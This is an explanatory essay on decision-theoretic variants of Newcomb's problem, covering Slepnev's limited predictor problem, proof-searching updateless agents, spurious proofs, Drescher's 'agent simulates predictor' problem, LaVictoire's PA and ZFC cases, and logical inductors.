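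Newcomb's problem is easier for the predictor in one respect, because the exponential threshold is for near-perfect prediction, whereas evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 0.5005. Putting R = 0.5005 into the formula above gives a minimum memory of less than a millionth of k bits. For an agent with a million states, that is less than one bit, which is no obstacle. The formula doesn't show that so small a predictor could succeed, but the theorems give no reason to think that accuracy slightly above chance requires an exponential advantage.

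If Newcomb's problem is repeated and the predictor relies on the agent's past choices, the agent also has a reason to be predictable, because one-boxing now makes the predictor more likely to fill the box in later rounds. Causal decision theory (CDT) can therefore recommend one-boxing before the last round. An agent may build up a perfect record of one-boxing and still take both boxes once it knows that no further round will follow.

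## What happens if the predictor can run the agent for only N steps?

A predictor that simulates the agent needs a rule for what to forecast if it runs out of time. In March 2012 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who writes on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it, posed a version of Newcomb's problem with such a rule. The predictor runs a copy of the agent for N steps. If the copy answers in that time, the predictor forecasts that answer. Otherwise, it assumes the agent will take both boxes. Slepnev called this the limited predictor problem, and gave much of the credit for his analysis to Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT).

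The agent may go on deliberating after N steps, but this affects what it can win:

| | Agent answers within N steps | Agent answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is wrong only about agents that one-box after more than N steps, and those agents get nothing. An agent that copies the predictor's whole calculation always takes too long to decide within N steps, because simulating N steps takes it more than N steps of its own. The predictor therefore forecasts "both boxes" for any such agent, and that is the only forecast the agent can find this way.

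A program that immediately outputs "one box" gets the million. The problem is hard because Slepnev wanted a general agent, one that could read a description of any situation and work out what to do. It should still succeed if the two answers swap labels, or if the copy of its code inside the predictor contains extra spaces and comments. Such an agent needs some time to read and reason, so N can't be tiny. At first, Slepnev thought he could write one that would succeed for every N above some minimum.

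### Agents that search for proofs

Under UDT, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from the standpoint it held before any observation. Here the agent observes nothing about the boxes before choosing, so only UDT's method of evaluating options matters. The agent works out what choosing an option would logically imply about its payoff, as Nesov (2012) explains in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. *Ambient decision theory* describes a variant of UDT that does this in first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical proofs.

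Slepnev turned the idea into a program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). A program U represents the whole situation and outputs the payoff. U calls the agent's program, A, once to fill the boxes and once to make the choice. A has the source code of both programs. Neither program uses randomness, and U has no input that A could set, so U always outputs the same number. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) argues that the agent in UDT controls such programs. U's output depends on A's answer, and A can reason about that dependence before it has computed that answer.

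A searches all formal proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if A outputs a, then U outputs u", and outputs the a with the highest u. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, U calls the same program twice, so two such theorems are easy to prove from U's code alone. If A outputs "one box", U outputs 1,000,000, and if A outputs "both boxes", U outputs 1,000, so A one-boxes.

Since A gives only one answer, one of these theorems has a false premise. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Nesov shows how this could mislead the agent. Suppose A first finds proofs that one-boxing would get it $0 and that two-boxing would get it $1,000. It then takes both boxes, which makes the statement "A outputs one box" false. The theorem about getting $0 is therefore true, and its proof may have been valid.

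Slepnev calls such proofs spurious. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), he constructs an agent that fails because a malicious proof searcher gives it such a proof, and he credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* argues more generally that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about needs a theory of counterpossibles, or logically impossible suppositions.

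### With a halting oracle

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that says at once whether any given program ever stops. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev uses it to find out what is provable. The agent writes a program that goes through all proofs and stops if it finds one of a given statement. It then asks the oracle whether that program stops. Let S be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent works as follows:

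1. For each answer a, ask whether S proves that A will not output a. If it does, output a immediately.
2. For each a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A outputs a, then U outputs u".
3. Output the a with the highest u.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. It rules out spurious theorems. Suppose S proved that one-boxing would pay $42. S also proves that one-boxing would pay $1,000,000, so it would follow in S that A doesn't one-box. But if S proved that, the first step would make A one-box, and S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it can't prove that one-boxing would pay $42. Nesov points out that the agent is using the diagonal agent's method to stop its own formal system from predicting its choice.

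In the limited predictor problem, U fills the boxes by running a copy of A for N steps instead of calling A. The copy gives A's answer only if A finishes within N steps. The predictor also needs an oracle so that it can answer the copy's questions. A has very little to compute. If it considers only the four payoffs in the ordinary Newcomb problem, it asks the oracle at most ten questions, two in the first step of its algorithm and eight in the second.

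Each question has to include U's code, and therefore N, but writing N takes only about log₂ N bits. The agent's running time therefore grows with the number of digits in N, which grows far more slowly than N itself. Once N is large enough, S can prove that A finishes within N steps, so the predictor's copy gives the same answer as A. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

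No computer program can replace the oracle, because such a program would have to solve the halting problem. An agent made of ordinary code has to find its proofs itself, which takes time.

### When N has no short description

Suppose N is a number 1,000 bits long, which makes it roughly 10^301, and no description of it is shorter than its 1,000 binary digits. Nearly all numbers are close to this. Fewer than one 1,000-bit number in 250,000 has a description that saves 20 bits or more. Without an oracle, an agent that tries every possible proof in order of length then fails, for the following reason:

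1. The predictor's code must specify when to stop, so it is at least 1,000 bits long.
2. The predictor is part of U. A theorem about U has to specify U, so any proof the agent can use is also at least 1,000 bits long.
3. There are 2^1000 − 1 strings shorter than 1,000 bits, counting the empty one. N is at most 2^1000 − 1.
4. Even if the agent needs only one step to reject each string, it has therefore used N steps before it tries its first string of 1,000 bits.

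By then the predictor has stopped its simulation, assumed two-boxing and left the opaque box empty.

The real search would take much longer, because the proof contains more than N. If the rest of the proof takes 500 bits, the agent needs about 2^1500 steps, which is more than 10^150 times N. Choosing a larger random N doesn't help, because each extra bit doubles both the predictor's budget and the number of strings the agent has to try. So there is no minimum above which this agent succeeds for every N.

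### Which agents does this stop?

The result doesn't apply to the program that outputs "one box" immediately, or to an agent with a rule to one-box whenever it recognises Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor. Reading a 1,000-bit N and checking the code around it might take thousands of steps, far fewer than 10^301. But such a rule works only in situations the programmer foresaw, and Slepnev wanted an agent that would work out the answer for itself.

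Even a general agent can do better than an exhaustive search by trying short programs that write proofs and letting each one copy whatever it needs from the source code of U. That source code already contains the 1,000 bits of N, which an exhaustive search has to guess along with the rest of the proof. Suppose a 500-bit program writes the proof the agent needs. There are fewer than 2^501 programs of up to 500 bits, and N is at least 2^999, so the agent can run each one for 2^498 steps and still finish in time. With this method, a larger N helps because it gives the agent more steps without making the proof-writing program much longer.

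This isn't a complete solution, but it does show that the obstacle comes from guessing information the agent already has. The randomness of N doesn't make the problem unsolvable by reasoning. An agent that searches in a new order still needs a new argument that it won't find a spurious proof first, and Nesov stresses that even a correct proof system can mislead an agent if it lists theorems in a contrived order.

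For predictors that could physically exist, exhaustive search is hopeless even if N isn't random. Lloyd's figure of 10^120 operations for the whole universe puts N below 2^399, so a search limited to N steps can't try every 399-bit string. That is about fifty characters of text, and a proof that has to quote the code of both the predictor and the agent will almost certainly be longer.

### When N is huge but easy to define

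Some enormous numbers have short definitions, such as 2^(10^1,000,000). For these, Slepnev found a general agent that succeeds without an oracle. He adapted it from *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), which he had posted the day before. The original agent, for problems without a time limit, works as follows:

1. Search for proofs of "if A outputs a, then U outputs u" until there is at least one for each a.
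2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found so far. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one that A will not output some answer a. If there is one, output that a.
3. Otherwise, output the a with the highest u.

The second step serves the same purpose as the oracle. Suppose the agent finds a spurious proof of length L. That proof is probably at least as long as U's source code. In simple problems the intended proof isn't much longer than the source code, so the intended proof will be well under 10^L. The two proofs together show that A doesn't give the answer in question. The second step would detect this and make A give that answer, which is impossible if the axioms are sound. This protection fails if the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct such a problem, but he hadn't found one.

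In the limited predictor problem, A searches for theorems with an extra condition:

"If A outputs a, and A runs for fewer than g(L) steps, then U outputs u."

Here g(L) is an upper limit on A's total running time if the proofs it finds have length L. The intended proof for one-boxing assumes that A outputs "one box" in fewer than g(L) steps. If g(L) is less than N, the predictor's copy also finishes and outputs "one box", so the million is in the box.

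The proof relies on the general fact that a copy gives the same answer as the original if it runs for long enough. It can't go through the simulation step by step, because A would then have to find a proof that takes longer to write than A's own run lasts. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that even writing down what is on a machine's tape after a long run generally takes about as many symbols as the run had steps.

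Without the extra condition, A would need to prove that it will finish within N steps. Its finishing time depends on when its search succeeds, so A would have to prove something about the outcome of its own search. It isn't clear whether a short proof of this exists, and with the condition A doesn't need one.

N must be larger than g(L), which is roughly 2^(10^L) because there are about 2^L strings to try in the first step and about 2^(10^L) in the second. The definition of N must also fit into a proof of length L. The table shows what this requires if L is a million bits.

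| How the predictor's code defines N | Number it has to write out | Bits this takes |
|---|---|---|
| N in binary | N itself | about 10^1,000,000 |
| N = 2^k | k, which must be at least 10^1,000,000 | about 3.3 million, if it gives k in binary |
| N = 2^(10^k) | k, which must be slightly more than 1,000,000 | 20 |

Only the last definition fits into a million bits. Making the proof longer doesn't make the others fit, because g(L) grows too. With N = 2^k, for example, writing k always takes about 3.3 × L bits. In the last definition, N is a double exponential of k, and k can itself be exponentially larger than its number of digits. This is why Slepnev says that the agent succeeds when the code defines N with triple exponentials or in an even more compact notation. A number such as 2^(10^(10^7)) would be large enough for L = 1,000,000.

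Much of this size comes from protecting the agent against spurious proofs. When a reader asked why the second step has to search as far as 10^L, Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said that a fast-growing limit mainly makes it easier to prove things about the agent. If the search went only to 10 × L, then g(L) would be about 2^(10L), and N = 2^k would be enough with k a little above 10 × L. For L = 1,000,000, N would then have about three million digits, which is far smaller than before, but no physical predictor could run for close to that many steps.

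### Choosing how long to run

When A searches for proofs, it treats its running time the way it treats its answer. It assumes it will stop in fewer than g(L) steps and works out what follows. It then stops in time, which makes the assumption true, just as outputting "one box" makes the assumption "A outputs one box" true.

Slepnev suggests that an agent could choose its running time along with its answer. It could work out how its payoff depends on both, pick the best combination, and then produce it. If a situation paid $10 extra for an even number of steps, the agent could add one idle step if the count would otherwise be odd. The same approach could cover memory use and other properties of the program. The agent needs to keep correct track of how long it has been running, which Slepnev compares to the trick by which a program reconstructs its own source code.

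In the limited predictor problem, an agent never earns less by giving the same answer sooner, so it doesn't have to compare different running times. It only has to stop early enough. Answering sooner never lowers the payoff in the ordinary Newcomb problem either, because running time doesn't affect the payoff there.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent has no reason to decide quickly, because a quick answer can't change what is already in the box. A CDT agent takes both boxes, whether it decides quickly or slowly, and gets $1,000. Updateless decision theory (UDT) treats the prediction as depending on how long the agent's program runs, as well as on what it answers.

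### If running out of time counts as one-boxing

Suppose that the predictor fills the box when the copy hasn't finished after N steps, but otherwise follows the same rules. The payoffs are then:

| | Agent answers within N steps | Agent answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The best program now waits until N steps have passed and then takes both boxes. It gets $1,001,000 without searching for proofs and needs only a counter, which takes about 1,000 bits of memory for a 1,000-bit N. A two-boxer now earns a million dollars more by answering late. Answering sooner is no longer always at least as good, so an agent that compares payoffs under this rule would have to consider different running times.

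The agent that failed because N was random now does well too. Its search still runs past N steps, but this time the box is full when it chooses, so it gets at least $1,000,000. A CDT agent gets $1,001,000 if it happens to be slow and $1,000 if it is quick.

Waiting works only if the agent can run for more than N steps. An ordinary computer can do that within seconds if N is a billion, but no agent can if N is 10^301. In that case the best available program one-boxes promptly, as it would under the original rule. Extra computing power is worth $1,000 to an agent when running out of time counts as one-boxing. Under Slepnev's rule, it is worth nothing once the agent can find the right answer within N steps.

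The choice of rule also affects the predictor's accuracy. Under Slepnev's rule, the predictor misjudges slow one-boxers, who earn less than anyone else, so agents that want money have a reason to be predictable. The reversed rule removes that reason, because the predictor then misjudges slow two-boxers, who earn the most.

A predictor could also randomise, filling the box with probability q when the copy hasn't finished. An agent that waits and then takes both boxes expects q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, while an agent that one-boxes within N steps gets $1,000,000 for certain. Waiting has the higher expected payoff only if q is more than 0.999. If the predictor tosses a fair coin, for example, an agent that waits expects only $501,000.

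## Why can an agent that computes the prediction earn less?

In Slepnev's limited predictor problem, an agent can lose the million by taking too long to one-box, because the predictor simulates only N steps. Two years earlier, in April 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher had proposed a problem he called "agent simulates predictor" (ASP). In ASP, the predictor deduces the agent's choice from the agent's decision theory and computing power, without simulating the agent. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and is powerful enough to simulate the whole predictor.

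The agent reasons as follows:

1. It simulates the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast now has probability 1, and this stays the same whether the agent supposes that it will take one box or both. The agent therefore treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed.
3. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, whichever forecast the agent found, so it takes both boxes.

The predictor can follow this reasoning without knowing which forecast the agent will find. It concludes that the agent will two-box, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000.

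Suppose a UDT agent is too weak to simulate the predictor and so one-boxes, as in the ordinary problem. If the predictor can deduce this, it fills the box. The extra computing power therefore costs the stronger agent $999,000, but it costs an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) nothing, because CDT recommends two-boxing anyway. Drescher pointed out that the stronger agent would be better off with a decision theory that one-boxes here, as long as the predictor could deduce that it does.

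In ASP, the box is empty because the agent can work out the forecast. Some of Neal's participants could also work it out, but this didn't affect what was in the box, because the predictor used only facts like height and birthplace.

Slepnev presented ASP to a wider audience in a 2011 forum post, *Example decision theory problem*. In the comments, Drescher says he distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. The problem is consistent, though one reader objected that it contradicts itself because the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent assumes that the forecast would be the same whatever it chose. The forecast is correct, and the agent's assumption concerns an act that it doesn't perform. ASP raises the question of whether the agent should make that assumption.

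Another reader thought that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, would fail even in the ordinary Newcomb problem. AIXI could easily work out whether the box was full and would then take both boxes, which the predictor could easily foresee.

### A predictor with one extra axiom

Slepnev made the problem precise by modeling the agent and the predictor as proof searchers. The agent checks all proofs up to length M and picks the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor checks all proofs up to a much smaller length N, and if it proves what the agent will do, it fills or empties the box accordingly. The predictor also has an axiom the agent lacks, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent (it never proves a contradiction).

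Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor can then argue as follows:

1. The agent has enough time to trace the predictor's whole search, so it will find a proof that the box holds X dollars, whatever X is.
2. It will therefore also find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. Suppose that the agent one-boxes anyway. It picks the action with the highest proven payoff, so it must have found another proof, which gives one-boxing a payoff above X.
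4. If the agent really does one-box, its proof system can also prove that it does, by going through the agent's run. The system would then prove two different payoffs for the same choice, which is a contradiction.
5. The agent's system is consistent, so the agent two-boxes.

The predictor leaves the box empty and is right. Its argument is short because it skips the details of the agent's search. The agent can't use the same shortcut, because the argument relies on the agent's system being consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem that system can't prove its own consistency. The agent has to trace the predictor's search instead, which is why M must be much larger than N.

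One commenter on *Example decision theory problem* called the predictor's extra axiom an unfair advantage. The agent can't have a matching axiom that the predictor's system is consistent, because then both systems would be inconsistent. Suppose each system proves the other consistent. If the agent's system were inconsistent, the predictor's system could prove that it was, which would contradict its own axiom and make it inconsistent too. The agent's system can prove this implication. Since it also proves that the predictor's system is consistent, it proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. The same argument applies to the predictor's system.

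The commenter added that without the extra axiom the predictor couldn't prove what the agent will do. Another reader complained that Slepnev hadn't said what the predictor does in that case. This matters only if the predictor lacks the axiom. If it then left the box empty by default, the agent would find this out, take both boxes and get $1,000, as before. If it filled the box by default, the agent would take both boxes and get $1,001,000. So the agent's greater computing power hurts it only if the predictor can reason correctly about how the agent will use that power, or leaves the box empty by default.

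### Stronger axioms or a longer search

In Slepnev's version, the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has the longer search. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire later compared this arrangement with its reverse, using two formal systems, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the usual axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC is much stronger than PA. It proves that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true, but PA can't prove that ZFC is sound. ZFC's proof constructs the whole numbers as a set, checks that PA's axioms hold for that set, and shows that logical deduction from true statements leads only to other true statements.

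LaVictoire's agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the best payoff, $1,001,000, and takes that action if it finds one. Otherwise, it does the same for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. If every search fails, it takes both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call a procedure of this kind proof-based UDT. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and acts on whichever it finds. If it finds neither, it leaves the box empty.

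One side uses ZFC but considers only proofs up to some length L. The other uses only PA but has a halting oracle, which lets it consider proofs of every length.

Both cases rely on the fact that, for a program that outputs 1 or 2 within a known time limit, ZFC has a short proof that the program outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that it outputs 1. The "if" part holds because PA is sound. The "only if" part holds because PA can prove the result of any finite run by writing the run out step by step. ZFC can prove that such a PA proof exists without writing out the run, so the length of the ZFC proof grows only with the number of digits in the time limit.

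LaVictoire originally wrote that the PA proof for a run of T steps takes about T steps. A commenter corrected this, because a proof search depends on the number of symbols in a proof, and a proof that lists the tape after every step needs about T² symbols. A million-step run would therefore need around a trillion symbols instead of a few million. The commenter wasn't sure that a fixed number of proof steps would be enough to get from one tape to the next, but expected the total to be at most some fixed power of T. The correction doesn't affect LaVictoire's conclusions, because the side that uses PA has no length limit. If it had a finite limit instead of an oracle, the limit would have to be larger than he first suggested.

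### When the agent trusts the predictor

In the case that LaVictoire calls "agent trusts predictor", the agent uses ZFC with proofs up to length L, and the predictor uses PA with no limit. If L is large enough, the agent reasons and acts as follows:

1. The agent's search is finite, so the fact above applies to it. ZFC has a proof well under length L that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes.
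2. The predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. ZFC therefore proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing leads to $1,000.
3. The agent first looks for a proof of $1,001,000 and finds none. If it had found one for some action, it would have taken that action. ZFC could verify this, and would then prove that the payoff was $1,001,000, contradicting step 2. So as long as ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists.
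4. It then looks for a proof of $1,000,000. It can't find one for two-boxing, for the same reason, but it does find the one for one-boxing. It one-boxes.
5. The agent's run was finite, so PA proves that the agent one-boxed. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

In this case the agent gets $1,000,000. It can't compute the forecast by simulation, because the predictor has an oracle and the agent doesn't. It can prove only that the forecast will match its choice.

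Steps 3 and 4 also protect the agent from spurious proofs, without the separate step that Slepnev's agents use. If the agent could prove that it would not take an action, it could also prove that this action led to the best possible outcome, and so would take the action. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general argument.

### When the agent simulates the predictor

Now swap the two systems. The agent uses PA with no limit on length, and the predictor uses ZFC with proofs up to length L. LaVictoire shows that the predictor can now reason as follows:

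1. The predictor's search is finite, so ZFC proves that PA can establish the forecast, whatever it is.
2. Suppose the forecast is "one box", so that the box is full. PA then proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and the agent finds this proof in its first search. It can't instead act on a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000, because one-boxing would in fact pay $1,000,000, and PA proves only true statements. So the agent two-boxes.
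3. Suppose the forecast is "both boxes", so that the box is empty. The agent can't act on a proof of $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, since neither action would really pay that much. It goes on to look for a proof of $1,000 and finds one for two-boxing. So the agent two-boxes again.
4. The agent therefore two-boxes whatever the forecast is. All of this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

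The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The predictor is right in both arrangements, but only one of them gives the agent the million:

| Case | Agent | Predictor | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to length L | PA, proofs of any length | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to length L | $1,000 |

After the swap, the agent can no longer prove that one-boxing leads to a full box. The ZFC agent could prove that if it one-boxed, the predictor would have forecast it, because an unlimited PA search finds a proof of anything that a finite program does. The PA agent can't prove this about a predictor that stops its search at length L. It can trace that search, and it thereby proves that the forecast is "both boxes" and that one-boxing pays nothing.

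The PA agent also can't prove that the forecast is correct. If PA proved that the agent two-boxes, it would also prove that if the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,001,000, because a conditional with a false premise is true. The agent would then one-box in its first search, and PA would have proved something false. So the agent can prove what the predictor forecast, but only the predictor can prove what the agent will do. It is consistent with PA that the agent one-boxes and finds an empty box, which would mean only that ZFC had proved something false.

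### The same result with stronger oracles

LaVictoire also described a version, based on an idea by Jessica Taylor, in which neither side has a length limit. It uses Π1 statements, which claim that every whole number has some property that a finite calculation can check for any given number. The consistency of PA is an example, because it means that no whole number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. A halting oracle can settle any Π1 statement by determining whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever stops.

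PA+Π1 is PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. Searching all its proofs requires a second-level oracle, which determines whether a program ever stops even if that program can consult an ordinary halting oracle. ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound and that it proves or disproves every statement built from Π1 statements with "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose the agent searches ZFC with an ordinary halting oracle, and the predictor searches PA+Π1 with a second-level halting oracle. The agent's choice depends only on which of a few statements ZFC proves. "ZFC does not prove this statement" is a Π1 statement, since it means that no whole number encodes such a proof. PA+Π1 can therefore settle what the agent does. ZFC proves that PA+Π1 can do this, so the agent can prove that the forecast will match its choice. It therefore one-boxes and gets the million.

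If they swap systems, the agent can work out the prediction. The predictor proves that the agent will two-box in either case, so it leaves the box empty. This agent can answer questions that no computer could answer even with unlimited time, but it still gets only $1,000. The argument puts no limit on the length of proofs, so it doesn't depend on estimates of how long they are.

### Demanding nine dollars out of ten

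Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar loss in a bargaining game between a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She expects the agent to foresee her choice and write 1 if she writes 9, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her and finds that writing 1 pays it $1, while 0 and every number above 1 pay it nothing, so it writes 1. She has no reason to demand 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to choose 0.

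The agent earns $4 less than the $5 it would have received from an even split. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to that of a player who moves first, and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. They credit the game to Slepnev. A commenter in a later forum discussion, *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, thinks this credit is mistaken and claims to have been the first to present the game as a problem for UDT. The commenter also suggests that Drescher's problem is a distilled version of the game, just as Newcomb's problem is a distilled version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

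Whether the agent should have acted differently depends on what the human is responding to. If she would write 9 against any agent with a reputation for prediction, the agent can do no better than write 1, and an agent that insisted on 5 would get nothing. If she would have written 5 on learning that the agent always writes 5, the agent loses money because it is willing to accept $1. Her reasoning as described relies mainly on reputation, so the game is weaker evidence against UDT than ASP is. In ASP the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's actual decision theory, and an agent with a different one could get the million.

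### Is the agent wrong to take both boxes?

Arguably, LaVictoire's simulating agent does nothing wrong. A commenter on his two cases noted that the agent's formal system doesn't establish that the predictor's system is consistent, and that one could argue that two-boxing is right in that situation. By one-boxing, the agent would give up $1,000 because of a forecast it can't prove reliable, even though it has already calculated that the other box is empty.

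The same commenter still found the result worrying. Because the agent two-boxes, any statement that begins "if the agent one-boxes" is true, including both "it gets nothing" and "it gets $1,000,000". A proof search that found both, or neither, would at least give no reason to prefer one to the other, but this agent proves only that one-boxing pays nothing. It assigns one-boxing a low value because of which proofs its axioms happen to allow, even though an agent that one-boxed in a way the predictor could recognise would get the million.

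Mistrust is also a poor defence of two-boxing in Drescher's original version, because nothing in that version depends on the agent having weak axioms. The agent may be quite sure that the predictor is reliable, but once it knows the forecast, that reliability no longer affects its calculation.

Another argument against two-boxing is that an agent doesn't have to use all its computing power. A stronger agent can run the same program as a weaker one and leave its extra power unused, so if it earns less, the cause is its rule for using that power. A commenter on Slepnev's formal version similarly argued that generating the proof about the forecast doesn't hurt the agent unless it acts on it. This seems right for ASP, where a program that always one-boxes would get the million. But the argument doesn't show how a general-purpose agent could tell when to ignore what it has calculated, and ignoring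 it helps only if the predictor can foresee that the agent will do so.

Soares and Fallenstein treat proof-based UDT as an unfinished attempt to define good decisions. They warn that it may fail when its axioms are too weak for the proofs it needs, which may well happen when other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do. LaVictoire's simulating agent faces a predictor that searches for such proofs.

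In the discussion under *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, one participant answered that being harmed by your own predictive power is "just life when interacting with other agents". In some games, the other players have an incentive to remove a player who is too rational, and no decision rule can prevent every such loss. But in those games the others penalise the ability itself, however the player would use it. Drescher's predictor leaves the box empty because it expects the agent to two-box, and it would fill the box for an equally powerful agent that it could see would one-box.

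### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory can do well in every situation, since someone could punish everyone who uses it. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, posted in January 2019, takes this point from the paper that introduced functional decision theory. One example is a problem that punishes every agent except those that choose options alphabetically. The paper defends Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. The post accepts this defence but questions whether it covers ASP, because a limited predictor may only be able to predict agents whose algorithms are simple enough.

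The post is right that an agent's earnings depend on more than its choice. Two agents might both one-box, one after running two lines of code and the other after a calculation too complicated for the predictor to analyse. The predictor fills the box for the first agent. If it assumes two-boxing when it can't tell, it leaves the box empty for the second. In the limited predictor problem, too, agents that make the same choice can earn different amounts.

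A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* raises a related objection by distinguishing a strategy, which assigns an action to each possible observation, from a decision theory, which takes a description of the world and the agent's preferences and returns a strategy. If the world's response may depend only on the strategy, then Drescher's problem is ill-posed, because his predictor looks at the decision theory. But this restriction leaves no room for computing limits. A strategy is a complete table of choices, so a predictor that had it could look up the answer. A limited predictor has only the agent's program and must use whatever facts about it are easiest to reason from.

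One participant in the 2019 discussion had defined three classes of fair problem for UDT and found them basically equivalent. The classes were single-player games, programs with a halting oracle (the setting of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*), and formulas in provability logic. ASP doesn't translate into any of these, and the participant agreed that it doesn't seem fair in spirit. But none of the three covers ordinary programs without oracles, and the participant hadn't been able to define a class that does. ASP's failure to fit these classes is therefore weak evidence about whether it is unusual among problems with ordinary programs.

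Another participant asked why anyone should want a definition of fairness that leaves ASP out. If one decision theory does well on problems like ASP and badly on others, and a second does the reverse, a combined theory could work out which kind of problem it faces and use the theory that suits it. This argument is a reason to doubt the post's conjecture that doing well on ASP would mean doing worse elsewhere. But it leaves out a difficulty specific to ASP, which is that the combined theory gets the million only if the weak predictor can also follow the theory's procedure for sorting problems and see that it leads to one-boxing.

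ASP looks fairer when repeated. A contributor to the same discussion imagines a long sequence of rounds with more computing power available in each, so that the agent and the predictor can both simulate all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them by learning from patterns. If the agent always acts on the same policy, the predictor eventually learns it, so the agent's policy matters and its source code doesn't. An agent that keeps one-boxing then finds the box full.

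This doesn't explain why a weak predictor should be right in the first round. In a separate discussion, a commenter argued that it makes little sense to assume that a predictor far weaker than the agent will probably be right from the start, since the agent could compute the forecast and do the opposite. Slepnev's and LaVictoire's predictors get a single choice right, but only because they have a proof about how the agent decides. The commenter also asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right in the first round. A long record of forecasts about weaker agents wouldn't be enough, because none of those agents could have calculated the forecast before choosing.

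## Can a stronger agent decide early enough for a weaker predictor?

In "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute the prediction before choosing, an agent that does so ends up with $1,000. Suppose instead that the agent had an hour to deliberate but settled its choice in the first second, before it could know the prediction. A predictor with a few seconds of computing time could repeat that first second and see what the agent had decided. But the agent would then be deciding when it knew least. In 2017 Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to use programs called logical inductors to decide early without discarding what the agent learns later.

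### Logical inductors

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should presumably give the claim a probability of 10 per cent.

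A logical inductor gives probabilities of this second kind and revises them in rounds called days. It works like a market:

1. Each day a theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a growing list.
2. The inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so the price serves as a probability.
3. Programs called traders buy and sell shares at these prices.
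4. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This covers every trader whose computing time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

The full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), gives an algorithm that meets this condition. The inductor has to learn any pattern that an efficient program could exploit. If an efficient program writes out one provable statement per day, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth statement on day n tends to 1 as n grows, even if proving the statement takes far longer than n days. These probabilities act as share prices, so if they stayed too low, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying shares in the statements and waiting for the proofs.

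A weak predictor needs this ability. If an agent one-boxes in every round, the statements "the agent one-boxes in round n" form such a list, so an inductor will come to expect one-boxing without running the agent, however long the agent deliberates.

The diagonal agent, which does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts, is still a problem. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a statement is true exactly when the inductor's own probability for it on day n is below some number p, that probability converges to p as n grows. An agent that one-boxes exactly when the inductor gives one-boxing less than 50 per cent therefore keeps the inductor close to 50 per cent. That is a reasonable probability, but a predictor that rounds it to a definite forecast will be wrong every time.

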